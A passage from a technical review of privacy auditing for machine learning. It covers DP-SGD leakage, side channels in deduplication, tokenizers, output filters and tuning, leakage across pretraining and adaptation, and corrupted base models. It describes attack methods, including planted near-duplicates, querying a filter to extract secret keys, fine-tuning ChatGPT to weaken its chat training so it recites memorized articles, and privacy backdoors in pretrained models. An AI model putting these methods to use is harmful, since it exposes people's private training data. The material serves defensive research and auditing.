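Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, tried to estimate what hiding is worth in practice. They calculated the exact leakage of the final model for a linear loss, where gradients do not depend on the weights and the toy example holds exactly. They also allowed for random batches. If each of T steps includes the canary with probability q, the number of times it takes part follows a binomial distribution, and the adversary has to distinguish

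Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where N(0, σ²T) is Gaussian noise with variance σ²T. With q = 1 this is the canary in every step, and the result is the same whether or not the adversary sees the steps. For q below 1 the formula gives a smaller ε than the standard proof. It is a theorem for linear losses and only a rule of thumb for neural networks.

They compared the formula with audits of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and of Gemma 2, a Google language model they fine-tuned on conversations. For the CIFAR-10 audit, they trained 512 models with the canary and 512 without it.

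| Model | Batch size | Proved ε, all steps visible | ε from the linear formula, final model only | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches raised the proved ε for Gemma 2 from 8 to 26 but hardly changed the values in the other two columns or the quality of the models. This is probably because, with small batches, the canary enters few steps but stands out more in each. An adversary who sees the steps can detect it there, while one who sees only the final model has to detect it through the noise of the whole run. If so, the usual advice to train privately with very large batches may reflect the proof technique more than any real gain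 in privacy.

The wide gap between the last two columns is harder to interpret. Real data may protect a record more than the linear formula predicts, or the attacks may just have been poor. When Steinke and colleagues set all the other gradients to zero and ran 100,000 trials on each side, the measured ε came close to the formula except when training took very few steps. An adversary who controls the data can thus reach the formula's value, but no published attack on ordinary data has exceeded it.

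The true leakage can also be higher than the formula predicts. Adding a simple bowl-shaped penalty on the weights pushed it above the prediction, but by no more than 3% in the paper's comparisons. A contrived penalty pushed it far higher. At each step, this penalty moved the content of every weight into the next one and multiplied it by a large constant, so the final weights held a noisy log of the entire run. Hiding the steps then gave no protection, because anyone could read them off the final model. No sensible developer would train this way, but the example shows that the formula is not a guarantee, so the ε to report as proved remains the standard one.

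Work from 2026 has not closed the gap between measured and proved ε. Modi and colleagues added a filter that discards suspicious records during training, which lowered the measured ε for planted records (canaries) to roughly zero in some tests, while the proved ε did not change. They acknowledge that this may only mean that auditors need better canaries.

Even when the training steps are hidden, ε can understate the leakage if it was computed for the wrong kind of privacy. Most DP software counts privacy loss under the add/remove convention, which protects the fact that a person is in the data. An attacker may already know that and want to learn something else, such as the person's diagnosis. Pradhan and colleagues audited this case in the hidden state setting by swapping one record for another. In their strongest version on ordinary data, the two records contribute gradients of maximum length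 C in opposite directions, so the shift the adversary has to detect is 2C instead of C. The leakage could exceed the ε reported by add/remove accounting, although it stayed within the bound for swapped records. In the toy example with the canary in all 100 steps, such a swap doubles μ from 1 to 2. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that raises ε from about 4.4 to about 10, even for an adversary who sees only the sum.

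## Steps around training: data cleaning, tokenizers, tuning and filters

The audits of DP-SGD described so far cover the steps from the training dataset to the trained model, but a deployed system has more parts. Before training, developers remove duplicates, fill in missing values, try out settings and, for a language model, build a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. After training, filters check users' queries and the model's answers. Any of these parts may use private data, and the ε proved for DP-SGD does not cover what they reveal.

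Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that components around a model can let an attacker learn far more about the training data, or about other users' queries, than the model alone would reveal. They call these components privacy side channels. Their attacker sends queries, reads the system's answers and knows which components are in use. In some attacks, the attacker also plants training records.

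### How one record becomes ten

DP-SGD's guarantee compares neighbouring datasets as they are when training starts, but people hand over their records earlier. If a step before training treats each record on its own, for example by cropping a photo or rejecting an impossible birth date, neighbouring datasets stay neighbouring and the guarantee carries over. A step can break the guarantee if its treatment of one record depends on others.

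Suppose a hospital's filter removes near-duplicate scans. The raw data contain nine scans that are too different from each other to count as duplicates, but Anna's scan resembles all nine. The filter keeps the nine if Anna's scan is absent. If her scan is present, the filter keeps it and drops the nine, so a difference of one record in the raw data becomes a difference of ten in the training set.

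Getting from one training set to the other takes ten single-record changes, and each can multiply the probability of an outcome by e^ε. With δ = 0, the guarantee for Anna is therefore

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(10ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A model trained with ε = 1 protects Anna only at ε = 10, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 2.7. Any positive δ also grows, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^(9ε)). At ε = 1, a δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 0.13, which is far too large for a failure probability. These are upper bounds, and the actual leak depends on how easily someone can tell from the model that the nine scans are missing.

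### Attacks on deduplication

Developers remove duplicates partly to protect privacy, because models memorize repeated records more readily. Debenedetti and colleagues used this step to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. To learn whether a photo was in the training data, the attacker plants a copy with a wrong label. If the filter drops every image that occurs more than once, it removes the planted copy when the original is present. The attacker then queries the trained model on the photo. High confidence in the wrong label means the copy survived, so the original was absent.

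Some filters keep one image from each group of duplicates. The planted copy then survives half the time even when the target is present, which weakens the attack. If the filter also catches near-duplicates, the attacker can recreate the arrangement around Anna's scan. The filter in the experiment turned each image into a vector of length 1 and called two images duplicates if their dot product was at least α = 0.9. Rotate the space so that the target is (1, 0, 0, …). The attacker then constructs images whose vectors are

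(α, √(1 − α²), 0, …), (α, 0, √(1 − α²), …), and so on.

Each has a dot product of 0.9 with the target but only 0.81 with each of the others, so the filter drops them as a group only if the target is present.

| Deduplication rule | Planted images per target | True positives at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| none (best earlier attack) | 8 | 6.3% |
| drop all copies | 1 | 98.0% |
| keep one of several exact copies | 1 | 40.9% |
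| keep one of several near-duplicates | 8 | 90.4% |

They then planted 256 near-duplicates of one image and trained with DP-SGD after deduplication. When the proved ε was 1, 1.5 and 3, the measured ε was at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. The exact sizes need some caution because they must rest on an extrapolation, such as the conversion through μ. They trained 128 models. Even with 128 on each side and a perfect attack, converting error rates directly to ε could certify only about 3.5 at 95% confidence.

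Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, which is reasonable because repeated records also weaken privacy. If training protects each record at ε = 1, a patient whose record appears ten times has protection only at ε = 10. Repeated records are common in web data, while an attacker usually has to create the harmful arrangement of near-duplicates.

Defences against poisoned data can leak information in the same way. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of participants who send similar updates. An attacker who imitates a target's data can join the training and check whether the model learns from the attacker's images. If it does not, the target is probably taking part. This guess was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attacker who did not use the side channel.

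### Tokenizers

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string that is rare elsewhere can enter the vocabulary because it appears often in one source. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains the usernames of several Reddit users.

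Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover even a tokenizer's secret vocabulary by querying the model. The attacker writes a prompt that states a favourite colour, red, then repeats a candidate string many times and asks for the colour. If the string is one token, the whole prompt fits in the model's input window and the model outputs "red". If it is two tokens, the repeated text takes up twice as many tokens and pushes the stated colour out of the window. Recovering GPT-2's vocabulary this way took about 820 million queries.

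Attackers rarely need to go to that trouble, because many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check bills based on token counts. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on a random half of 4,133 websites, then tried to tell from the tokenizers which sites were in that half. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random site from the training half scores higher than a random site from the other half, where 0.5 is guessing. The best attack compared the target vocabulary with those of 96 tokenizers that the attacker had trained, some with each site and some without it. It reached an AUC of 0.69 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.77 for 200,000, the size of a recent OpenAI tokenizer.

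Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain the leak with a threshold. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and a nickname appears 300 times on one site and 800 times elsewhere. The nickname becomes a token only if that site is in the training text. A word with a million occurrences elsewhere becomes a token either way, so its presence doesn't show whether the site was included. They therefore measured how much of a site's text falls on rare tokens. With 20 or fewer comparison tokenizers, this raised the AUC at 200,000 tokens to 0.875. The improvement was smaller at a 1% false positive rate, where false accusations matter most. There the attack found 36.8% of the member sites, up from 34.6%, and at 80,000 tokens it found fewer than the older attack.

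At realistic vocabulary sizes, none of the defences Jain and colleagues tried reduced a knowledgeable attacker to random guessing. Randomizing the order of merges left the AUC at about 0.71. Removing tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences lowered it to about 0.59 but deleted roughly 115,000 tokens. Capping each site's contribution seemed to work with a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens (AUC 0.52) but failed with 200,000 (0.73). Jain and colleagues did not test a tokenizer trained with differential privacy.

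Both studies concern whole websites, and Tong and colleagues found larger datasets easier to detect, so the results provide little evidence about a single person's paragraph. They still matter for deciding where to draw the threat boundary. If a hospital builds a tokenizer from its patient notes and then trains the model with DP-SGD, the vocabulary is a second release that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Building the tokenizer from unrelated public text avoids this problem.

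### Value ranges and other preprocessing

Tables of numbers have a similar weak point. Many programs that generate synthetic data first divide each column into intervals between its smallest and largest value. If the oldest patient is 104, that age sets the edge of the last interval. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) tested generators with ε = 1 that read these limits directly from the data. Attacks on worst-case records succeeded almost perfectly, regardless of the private generator or the method of forming intervals. When the limits were estimated with differential privacy instead, the attacks fell to the level of guessing, and the synthetic data lost 2.5% to 8% of its usefulness on average. *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) recommends taking the limits from a trusted outside source, such as a census codebook, where one exists,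 because this uses none of the privacy budget.

An analyst can also keep an ordinary preprocessing step and calculate its cost. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, count how far one person's record can move the other records, as well as how many it moves. Take a table of n records, each a vector of length at most 1, in which the analyst fills p missing values with the average of the known ones. Editing one record shifts that average by at most 2/(n − p), so the filled-in values move by at most 2p/(n − p) in total. If the next step adds Laplace noise, a standard kind of noise for pure DP, with a guarantee of ε, the whole pipeline satisfies

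ε · (1 + 2p/(n − p)).

For 10,000 patients and 100 missing values, ε rises by only 2%, whereas counting the changed records would multiply it by about a hundred. Deduplication does not get this smaller increase because it removes records entirely. It multiplies ε by 1 + p, where p is here twice the size of the largest cluster of duplicates, so a largest cluster of five gives 11ε.

These bounds assume that the data are well behaved, with few missing values or no large clusters. The arrangement around Anna's scan violates that assumption, and in the worst case one record can cause nearly all the others to be removed. Hu and colleagues propose testing the assumption privately. The program counts how many records would have to change before the data violated the assumption, adds noise to the count, and produces no output if the noisy count is too low. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the test, the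 cut-off is about 12 records. They worked this out in full for one combination, compressing the data and then running noisy gradient descent, with a somewhat larger total ε.

### Tuning

Developers usually train a model several times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the best. If they judge the results on private data, the chosen setting is also an output of the pipeline. Suppose the hospital tries 20 learning rates without differential privacy and uses the best one for its differentially private run. When two rates are nearly tied, one patient's record can decide which wins. An adversary who knows all the other records can calculate which rate would have won without that patient, and no finite ε bounds the difference. The leak is small, though, because a choice among 20 options reveals at most 4.3 bits.

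Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that settings chosen from non-private runs can leak information about the training data. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the leak stays modest if every candidate run is itself differentially private. Simple composition would give a much weaker guarantee, with 20 runs at ε = 1 adding up to ε = 20. According to *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), the general bound for such a selection is exact for some private algorithms but overestimates the leak for DP-SGD.

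*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, advises developers to tune on similar public data where they can. Otherwise, it advises them to state which uses of the private data their ε covers, and ideally to give a second, weaker guarantee that includes the tuning. An auditor needs the same information, because an audit that fixes the learning rate in advance cannot detect what choosing that rate revealed about the private data.

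### Filters on answers and queries

Some systems block output that matches their training data. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a filter of this kind that users can turn on. The filter checks each answer against the training data, so it does not count as post-processing, and training the model with DP-SGD does not limit what the filter reveals.

If a filter blocks exactly the passages in the training data, any passage that the system prints was not in that data. A missing passage is harder to interpret, because the model might not have written it even without the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the passage many times in the prompt. A capable language model continues the pattern unless the filter stops it, so a failure to continue is good evidence that the passage was in the data. They applied a version of this test to successive changes in a popular code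 project and found that Copilot's training data ended around October 2021.

They also simulated a filter that guarded 1,000 private cryptographic keys and put it around GPT-Neo, an open language model. They added the keys only to the filter's list, so the model was never trained on them. The attack tested possible next tokens one at a time and recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. An audit of the model alone would have missed this leak, which came entirely from the filter.

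Filters on incoming queries can expose the model's users. Someone trying to fool an image classifier often sends many slightly altered versions of one picture, so one defence stores a fingerprint of every recent query and rejects close matches. If it compares queries across accounts, an attacker can upload a picture and learn from the rejection that another user has already sent it. In a test with 1,000 previously submitted images and 1,000 new ones, this attack made no errors. Comparing queries only within each account would prevent this leak, but attackers could then evade the filter by spreading their queries over several accounts. The training run's ε does not cover users' queries because it applies only to training records.

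### A filter that keeps neighbouring datasets neighbouring

Modi and colleagues designed the filter they added to DP-SGD so that it avoids the failure seen with deduplication. After each pass through the data, the trainer ranks the remaining records by a score, which in most tests was the largest coordinate of a record's gradient. For the image datasets, it then permanently discards the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

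A small example shows why the guarantee still holds. Suppose four records have the scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the trainer discards the top two, keeping 5 and 3. If we add a canary with a score of 8, the trainer discards 9 and 8 and keeps 7, 5 and 3. The canary is discarded in place of the record with score 7, so the two training sets still differ in exactly one record. In general, if two datasets have s records in common, discarding the k highest-scoring records from each leaves at least s − k in common, and the number of differences cannot grow.

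The argument requires a fixed quota, which deduplication lacks because the number of records it removes depends on the data. It also requires each record's score to depend on the other records only through the model, which the noise already protects. A record shared by both datasets then has the same score in each, given the same model. A score that compared each gradient with the average gradient would not meet this condition, because one new record could reorder the whole list. When both conditions hold, the usual composition proof works step by step.

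Modi and colleagues audited the method with an adversary who plants a record and sees only the final model. For each audit they trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it, at a proved ε of 10. A blank image on MNIST gave a measured ε of 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it. Other canaries gave similar results for small networks:

| Canary | MNIST, unfiltered | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered |
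|---|---|---|---|---|
| image altered to look like another class | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| mislabelled ordinary image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| image along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

Accuracy usually fell by about one percentage point or less, but on the shopping records it fell from 87.7% to 83.1% at a proved ε of 10.

For these values of ε, the auditors chose the threshold using the same models they scored and converted the error rates through μ. With a separately chosen threshold and the direct conversion, the blank image gave an ε of only 0.18 without the filter. The same method with 1,000 models gave 0.89 without the filter and 0 with it. The filter seems to help, but a rigorous audit of this size has little power to measure how much.

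A measured ε near zero could mean that the filtered algorithm leaks much less than the proof allows. Canaries are unusual by design, so the filter often removes them before the model has memorized them. The audits could also be missing a leak, because researchers designed these canaries for ordinary DP-SGD. Less unusual records can stay in training to the end, and differential privacy has to protect them too. Modi and colleagues used 1,000 models to look for exposed records among the ordinary MNIST images. None leaked nearly as much as the unfiltered canary, which suggests that the filter does reduce leakage, at least for that dataset.

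They then tried to design a canary that would escape the filter. An optimizer adjusted an image to lower an untrained model's loss on the image's wrong label, with a penalty whenever the image's gradient exceeded the filter's cut-off. The best version lasted until about pass 17 of 100 on average, compared with pass 6 without the penalty. It was also a weaker canary. Without the filter, its measured ε was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the starting image. With the filter, its measured ε was 0. This is limited evidence against a hidden leak, because the optimizer did not target how detectable the image would be after training.

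Adversaries who inserted gradients directly did much better. When Modi and colleagues inserted 500 identical gradients just below the cut-off, the measured ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. This does not contradict the proved value of 10, which applies to a single record. In another attack, 500 gradients pointed one way and 600 slightly smaller ones pointed the other way, cancelling them out. The filter removed the first group, so nothing cancelled the second, and the measured ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26. Filtering can therefore increase the leakage about a group of records, even though the guarantee for each individual record stays the same.

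The attempt to repeat the cancellation with planted records failed because the attackers could not control the size of their gradients throughout training and the filter consistently caught only about 1% of them. So a trainer who computes all gradients in-house has some protection against this attack, but that protection is unproven and is inferred only from the failure of the constructions tried so far.

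## Pretraining followed by adaptation

A hospital that wants a language model for its patient notes usually adapts a base model already pretrained on a huge collection of general text. If the hospital adapts the model with DP-SGD at ε = 1, the guarantee compares two adaptations that start from the same base model and differ in one note. The guarantee holds for any starting weights, and therefore for any pretraining text.

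The guarantee does not cover what the base model already contains. Suppose Anna once described her illness on a public forum, the post ended up in the pretraining data, and the base model memorized it. Her hospital note contains much the same account. The adapted model may repeat her story, and the claim of ε = 1 would still be correct, because the model would have repeated it without her note too. Composition cannot give Anna a guarantee covering both stages, since ordinary pretraining has no finite ε to add.

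### Two bits and four audits

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) extends the usual audit game to cover both pretraining and adaptation. Let S be the pretraining data, D the adaptation data and x the record in question.

1. The challenger flips two coins, a and b.
2. It trains a base model θ on S, adding x if a = 1.
3. It adapts θ to D, adding x if b = 1, and obtains the adapted model θ′.
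4. It sends θ′ to the attacker.
5. The attacker computes its guesses for a and b from θ, θ′ and x.

Steps 4 and 5 are inconsistent because the challenger sends only the adapted model, but the attacker's function also takes the base model. Marek and colleagues decide separately for each audit what the attacker receives, so an audit report has to state what was released to the attacker as well as the name of the audit.

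| Audit | Models received | What the attacker knows | Hypotheses compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | θ | nothing about x in advance | a = 0 or a = 1 |
| Adaptation | θ′ | not whether x is in S | b = 0 or b = 1 |
| Joint | θ and θ′ | x is not in S | (a, b) = (0, 0) or (0, 1) |
| Joint | θ and θ′ | x is in S | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Joint | θ and θ′ | x is in both datasets or in neither | (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
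| Pretraining data after adaptation | θ and θ′ | x is not in D | (0, 0) or (1, 0) |

When the attacker already knows whether x is in S, only b differs between the two hypotheses, so the ε of the adaptation limits what any attack can achieve, even if the base model has memorized x word for word. When x is in both datasets or in neither, a and b change together, and private adaptation sets no limit. Real cases often lie between these two. In the game, a and b are independent coin flips, but a patient who writes on forums about an illness is more likely than a stranger to appear in the hospital's notes, so evidence about a is also evidence about b.

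The audit of pretraining data after adaptation is flawed as written because it gives the attacker the base model θ. Since x is not in D, the adapted model θ′ depends on x only through θ. By the post-processing rule, an attacker who holds θ can learn nothing more about a from θ′, so the best possible attack does exactly as well as in the plain pretraining audit. To test whether adaptation hides pretraining data, the auditor has to withhold θ.

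### Pretraining data seen through the adapted model

Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023) had already run that version of the audit in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*. Their adversary could only query the fine-tuned model, which returned its confidence in every label. The adversary also knew the architecture, the training method and the distributions of both datasets.

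A fine-tuned classifier may lack the label a record had in pretraining, but its outputs can still carry traces of the record. In one experiment, among models with no label for dugongs, those pretrained on a particular dugong photo gave it higher confidence scores for "elephant" or "platypus". To detect these traces, the adversary pretrained and fine-tuned 128 models of its own, about half of them with the record in the pretraining data, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs.

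| Pretraining data → fine-tuning task | Part retrained | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet → Caltech 101 (photos of objects) | last layer | 41.5% |
| same | 34% of the weights | 26.5% |
| same | 96% of the weights | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → pet breeds | everything | 2.6% |
| Wikipedia text → topic classification (DBpedia) | last third of the weights | 8.8% |

For comparison, a direct attack on the Tiny ImageNet base model found 60.1%. Retraining more of the network or adapting it to an unrelated task hid the pretraining data better, but neither removed the leak.

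Private fine-tuning did little to stop the attack. For CIFAR-100 models fine-tuned on coarser labels, DP-SGD at ε = 0.5 lowered the attack's true positive rate from 16.1% to 10.7%. DP-SGD added noise only to the last layer, so the frozen layers underneath kept what they had learned in pretraining. Abascal and colleagues also tested about 1,000 records that were in both datasets. At ε = 1, the attack identified 12.6% of them at a 1% false positive rate, whereas a guarantee of ε = 1 covering both stages would have limited this to 2.7%. DP-SGD never protected the pretraining stage, so this result isn't a failure of the method, but a person who appears in both datasets cannot rely on the ε that the developer reports.

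Language models can also repeat pretraining text outright. *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023) describes a GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, that produced passages absent from those articles but easy to find online. Anyone who discovers a leaked passage therefore has to work out which stage it came from before trying to fix the leak. (Synthetic text that a developer samples from an adapted model and publishes is a further release, with audits of its own.)

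Adaptation can make such text easier or harder to extract, depending on who adapts the model and why. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), attackers recovered 54.9% of the extractable pretraining data from StarCoder2-15B, a model for writing code, but only 23.5% after fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found a smaller effect with 505 passages that a larger model was known to have memorized. After most kinds of adaptation, their model could still complete more than 460 of them word for word. The exception was prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors to steer the base model without changing its weights. At ε = 0.1, it reduced the number to about 430.

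That drop is weak evidence of protection. In the same setting, prefix tuning on a collection of books raised the model's loss on similar books from 3.01 to 3.39, so the noisy prefix was making the model worse in general. The base weights are also unchanged, so anyone who has them can remove the prefix and query the original model.

Fine-tuning can also make memorized text easier to extract. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface to weaken the training that makes it behave as a chatbot, which also makes it less likely to recite its training data. The fine-tuned model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorized before the fine-tuning, so an audit that only queried the deployed chatbot would have understated what a customer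 with fine-tuning access could extract. The paper calls it very plausible that the same approach would reveal large amounts of undiscovered memorization in frontier models, but this is a prediction.

### How much the adaptation data leaks

Marek and colleagues' benchmark mainly concerns whether a record was in the adaptation data. They needed models whose pretraining data is public, which ruled out GPT-4 and even open-weight models such as Llama. Their main model was Pythia 1B, which has a billion weights and was pretrained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. They repeated the tests on six other models pretrained on the Pile, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and on two models from the OLMo family.

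The adaptation datasets stood at different distances from the Pile:

- part of the Pile's own training text, from a collection of books called Bookcorpus2 (overlapping data);
- held-out books, computer code and Enron emails from the same sources, which the model had not seen (similar data);
- English chat dialogues with summaries, called SAMSum, and German Wikipedia (different data).

The models were adapted using full fine-tuning, head fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while head fine-tuning changes only the last layer. LoRA freezes the model and trains small matrices added to its layers, about a million parameters for Pythia 1B.

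The attack compares the adapted model's loss on a record with a reference model's loss, then checks whether the gap is unusual by comparing it with the gaps for other records. In the strongest version, the reference is a shadow model, which the attacker adapts from the same base model using another part of the same dataset. Without DP, this attack was close to perfect, with an average AUC of 0.98 on different data and 1.00 on the rest (0.5 is guessing). With DP, the averages for Pythia 1B were:

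| Adaptation | Different data, ε = 8 | Similar or overlapping, ε = 8 | Different data, ε = 0.1 | Similar or overlapping, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Head fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Text that was not in the pretraining data leaked about as much as text that was. At ε = 8, the held-out books averaged 0.77 and the books from the pretraining data averaged 0.76, and the two stayed close throughout training. A hospital therefore cannot make adaptation safe just by checking that none of its notes were in the pretraining data.

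Marek and colleagues also conclude that leakage rises as the adaptation data gets closer to the pretraining data. Their numbers support this less well. Prefix tuning accounts for most of the difference at ε = 8, and head fine-tuning shows the opposite. Of the two "different" datasets, only German Wikipedia leaked less (0.67 on average). SAMSum averaged 0.78, the same as the similar and overlapping data. The other Pile models give a mixed picture too:

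| Model | Different, ε = 8 | Similar or overlapping, ε = 8 | Different, ε = 0.1 | Similar or overlapping, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

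At ε = 8, similar data leaked more in six of the seven Pile models, sometimes by very little. At ε = 0.1, it leaked more only in Pythia 1B.

The developer also gains less from adapting to data that resembles the pretraining data. At ε = 8, private adaptation lowered the loss on SAMSum from 2.75 to about 2.46, but it barely changed the loss on held-out books, which stayed at about 3.0, while still exposing the records used for adaptation.

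### Scores that the guarantee should rule out

Some of the results at ε = 0.1 are too high to be leakage under a valid guarantee. With δ = 0, the limits that ε sets on an attack's error rates form two straight lines on a plot of true against false positives, and the lines meet where the false positive rate is 1/(e^ε + 1). The area under them, and so the highest possible AUC, is

e^ε/(e^ε + 1),

or 0.525 at ε = 0.1, the same as the limit on guessing a fair coin flip about one record. The benchmark ranks members against non-members of a single model, which amounts to swapping one record for another. If its ε follows the add/remove convention, the swap counts double and the limit rises to 0.55. A small δ barely changes it.

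Full fine-tuning on held-out code scored 0.80 at ε = 0.1, well above that limit and slightly above its own score of 0.78 at ε = 8. Marek and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, which appears only when the attacker used the shadow model as the reference. With the unadapted Pythia 1B as the reference, every score at ε = 0.1 was between 0.50 and 0.52. The shadow model was trained on another part of the same dataset, and if the non-members came from that part, using the shadow model would help the attacker identify them. But a shadow model as private as the target would raise the limit only to about 0.60, so something else must also be wrong, perhaps the noise or the privacy accounting.

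Until someone explains these scores, they are a poor basis for ranking the four methods at ε = 0.1. They also weaken Marek and colleagues' advice to use an ε below 0.1. The scores at ε = 8 do not have this problem, since the guarantee there allows an AUC of up to 0.9997.

### What the attacker needs to know

At ε = 8, the attack's success depended heavily on the reference model. For Pythia 1B on similar or overlapping data, the average AUC was 0.78 with the shadow model and 0.55 with the unadapted base model. An attack without a reference, which looks only at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, scored 0.51. On different data, using the base model as the reference did not help either (0.51). Marek and colleagues warn that open base models make strong shadow models easy to build. However, the attacker also needs the training recipe and more data of the same kind. Few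 outsiders have a second batch of notes from the same hospital, though a former employee might.

The low scores without a shadow model may partly reflect weak attacks. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents an attack that checks whether a model gives the correct token an unusually high probability where it predicts the wrong one. The attack does not require training a reference model. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it found 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. This shows that the strongest known attack can quickly become outdated, though it does not show how well the new attack would work against DP fine-tuning.

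Marek and colleagues also planted canaries, short strings of tokens placed in front of 1% of the adaptation records, and measured their exposure by ranking each one against 256 unseen strings. Exposure is about 8 when the canary ranks first and averages 1.44 when the model has not memorized it. Without DP, random canaries reached an average exposure of 6.7 on different data with prefix tuning, but only 2.6 with LoRA. With DP, most results were close to 1.44. The test used no reference model, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who has one.

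### How far the benchmark carries

LoRA comes out well in most of these comparisons. *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks* (Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash, 2024) likewise found that DP combined with LoRA-style adapters gave the best protection of the methods it reviewed. But the training settings can matter as much as the method. At ε = 8, LoRA on German Wikipedia had an AUC of 0.59 in the main tests but reached 0.77 in a separate search for more accurate models. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports more generally that tuning DP-SGD for accuracy at a fixed ε often makes the model leak more in practice. Marek and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by matching the methods on validation loss, though the match was sometimes poor, especially at ε = 0.1.

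The models are also tiny by current standards, and most of the attacks used a single reference model. It is unclear whether larger models would make the results better or worse. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* found that fine-tuning put the fine-tuning data at greater risk in smaller models than in larger ones, which would mean the benchmark overstates the risk for large models. Marek and colleagues joined all the text in a dataset and cut it into chunks of 256 tokens, and ε protects one chunk. A patient note of 1,000 tokens can span five chunks, so an ε of 8 per chunk could mean 40 for the note.

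### Base models that someone has tampered with

So far we have assumed that nobody tampered with the base model. Hospitals and small companies usually download theirs, and the publisher may have changed the weights. *Privacy Backdoors: Stealing Data with Corrupted Pretrained Models* (2024) shows that a malicious publisher can alter a model so that fine-tuning stores individual training examples in its weights. Someone who later obtains the weights can then read those examples. The model remains about as useful as before, so its performance gives the victim little warning. A second paper with the same main title, by Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), considers an adversary who can only query the fine-tuned model. Tampering with the base model made membership inference much more successful, both for language models and for CLIP, a model that links images and text.

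DP-SGD still limits leakage whatever the starting weights, but a tampered base model can bring the actual leakage much closer to the proved ε than attacks usually get. The first *Privacy Backdoors* paper measured leakage close to the bound in an end-to-end attack, an even stronger result than Annamalai and De Cristofaro obtained by choosing the starting weights. Some developers have accepted values of ε above 9 because they assumed that real attacks leak far less than the bound allows. A hospital that cannot vouch for the origin of its base model should choose an ε that it would accept even if an attack leaked the full amount that ε permits.

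## Several models released from overlapping data

A hospital that keeps its model in use will probably retrain it every few months, as new patients arrive and others ask for their data to be deleted. Most patients' records then go into several versions, and outsiders may keep copies of all of them. (A base model released together with its adapted version is already a pair of this kind.)

Auditing each version separately does not give an upper bound on what the versions leak together. Each audit measures a lower bound on ε, so two audits show only that the pair leaks at least as much as the larger measured value. An upper bound requires a proof, and the proof depends on how the hospital generates the noise in each version.

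### Releases with fresh noise

The square-root rule for combining the μ's of two releases extends to any number, provided the hospital draws new, independent noise for each:

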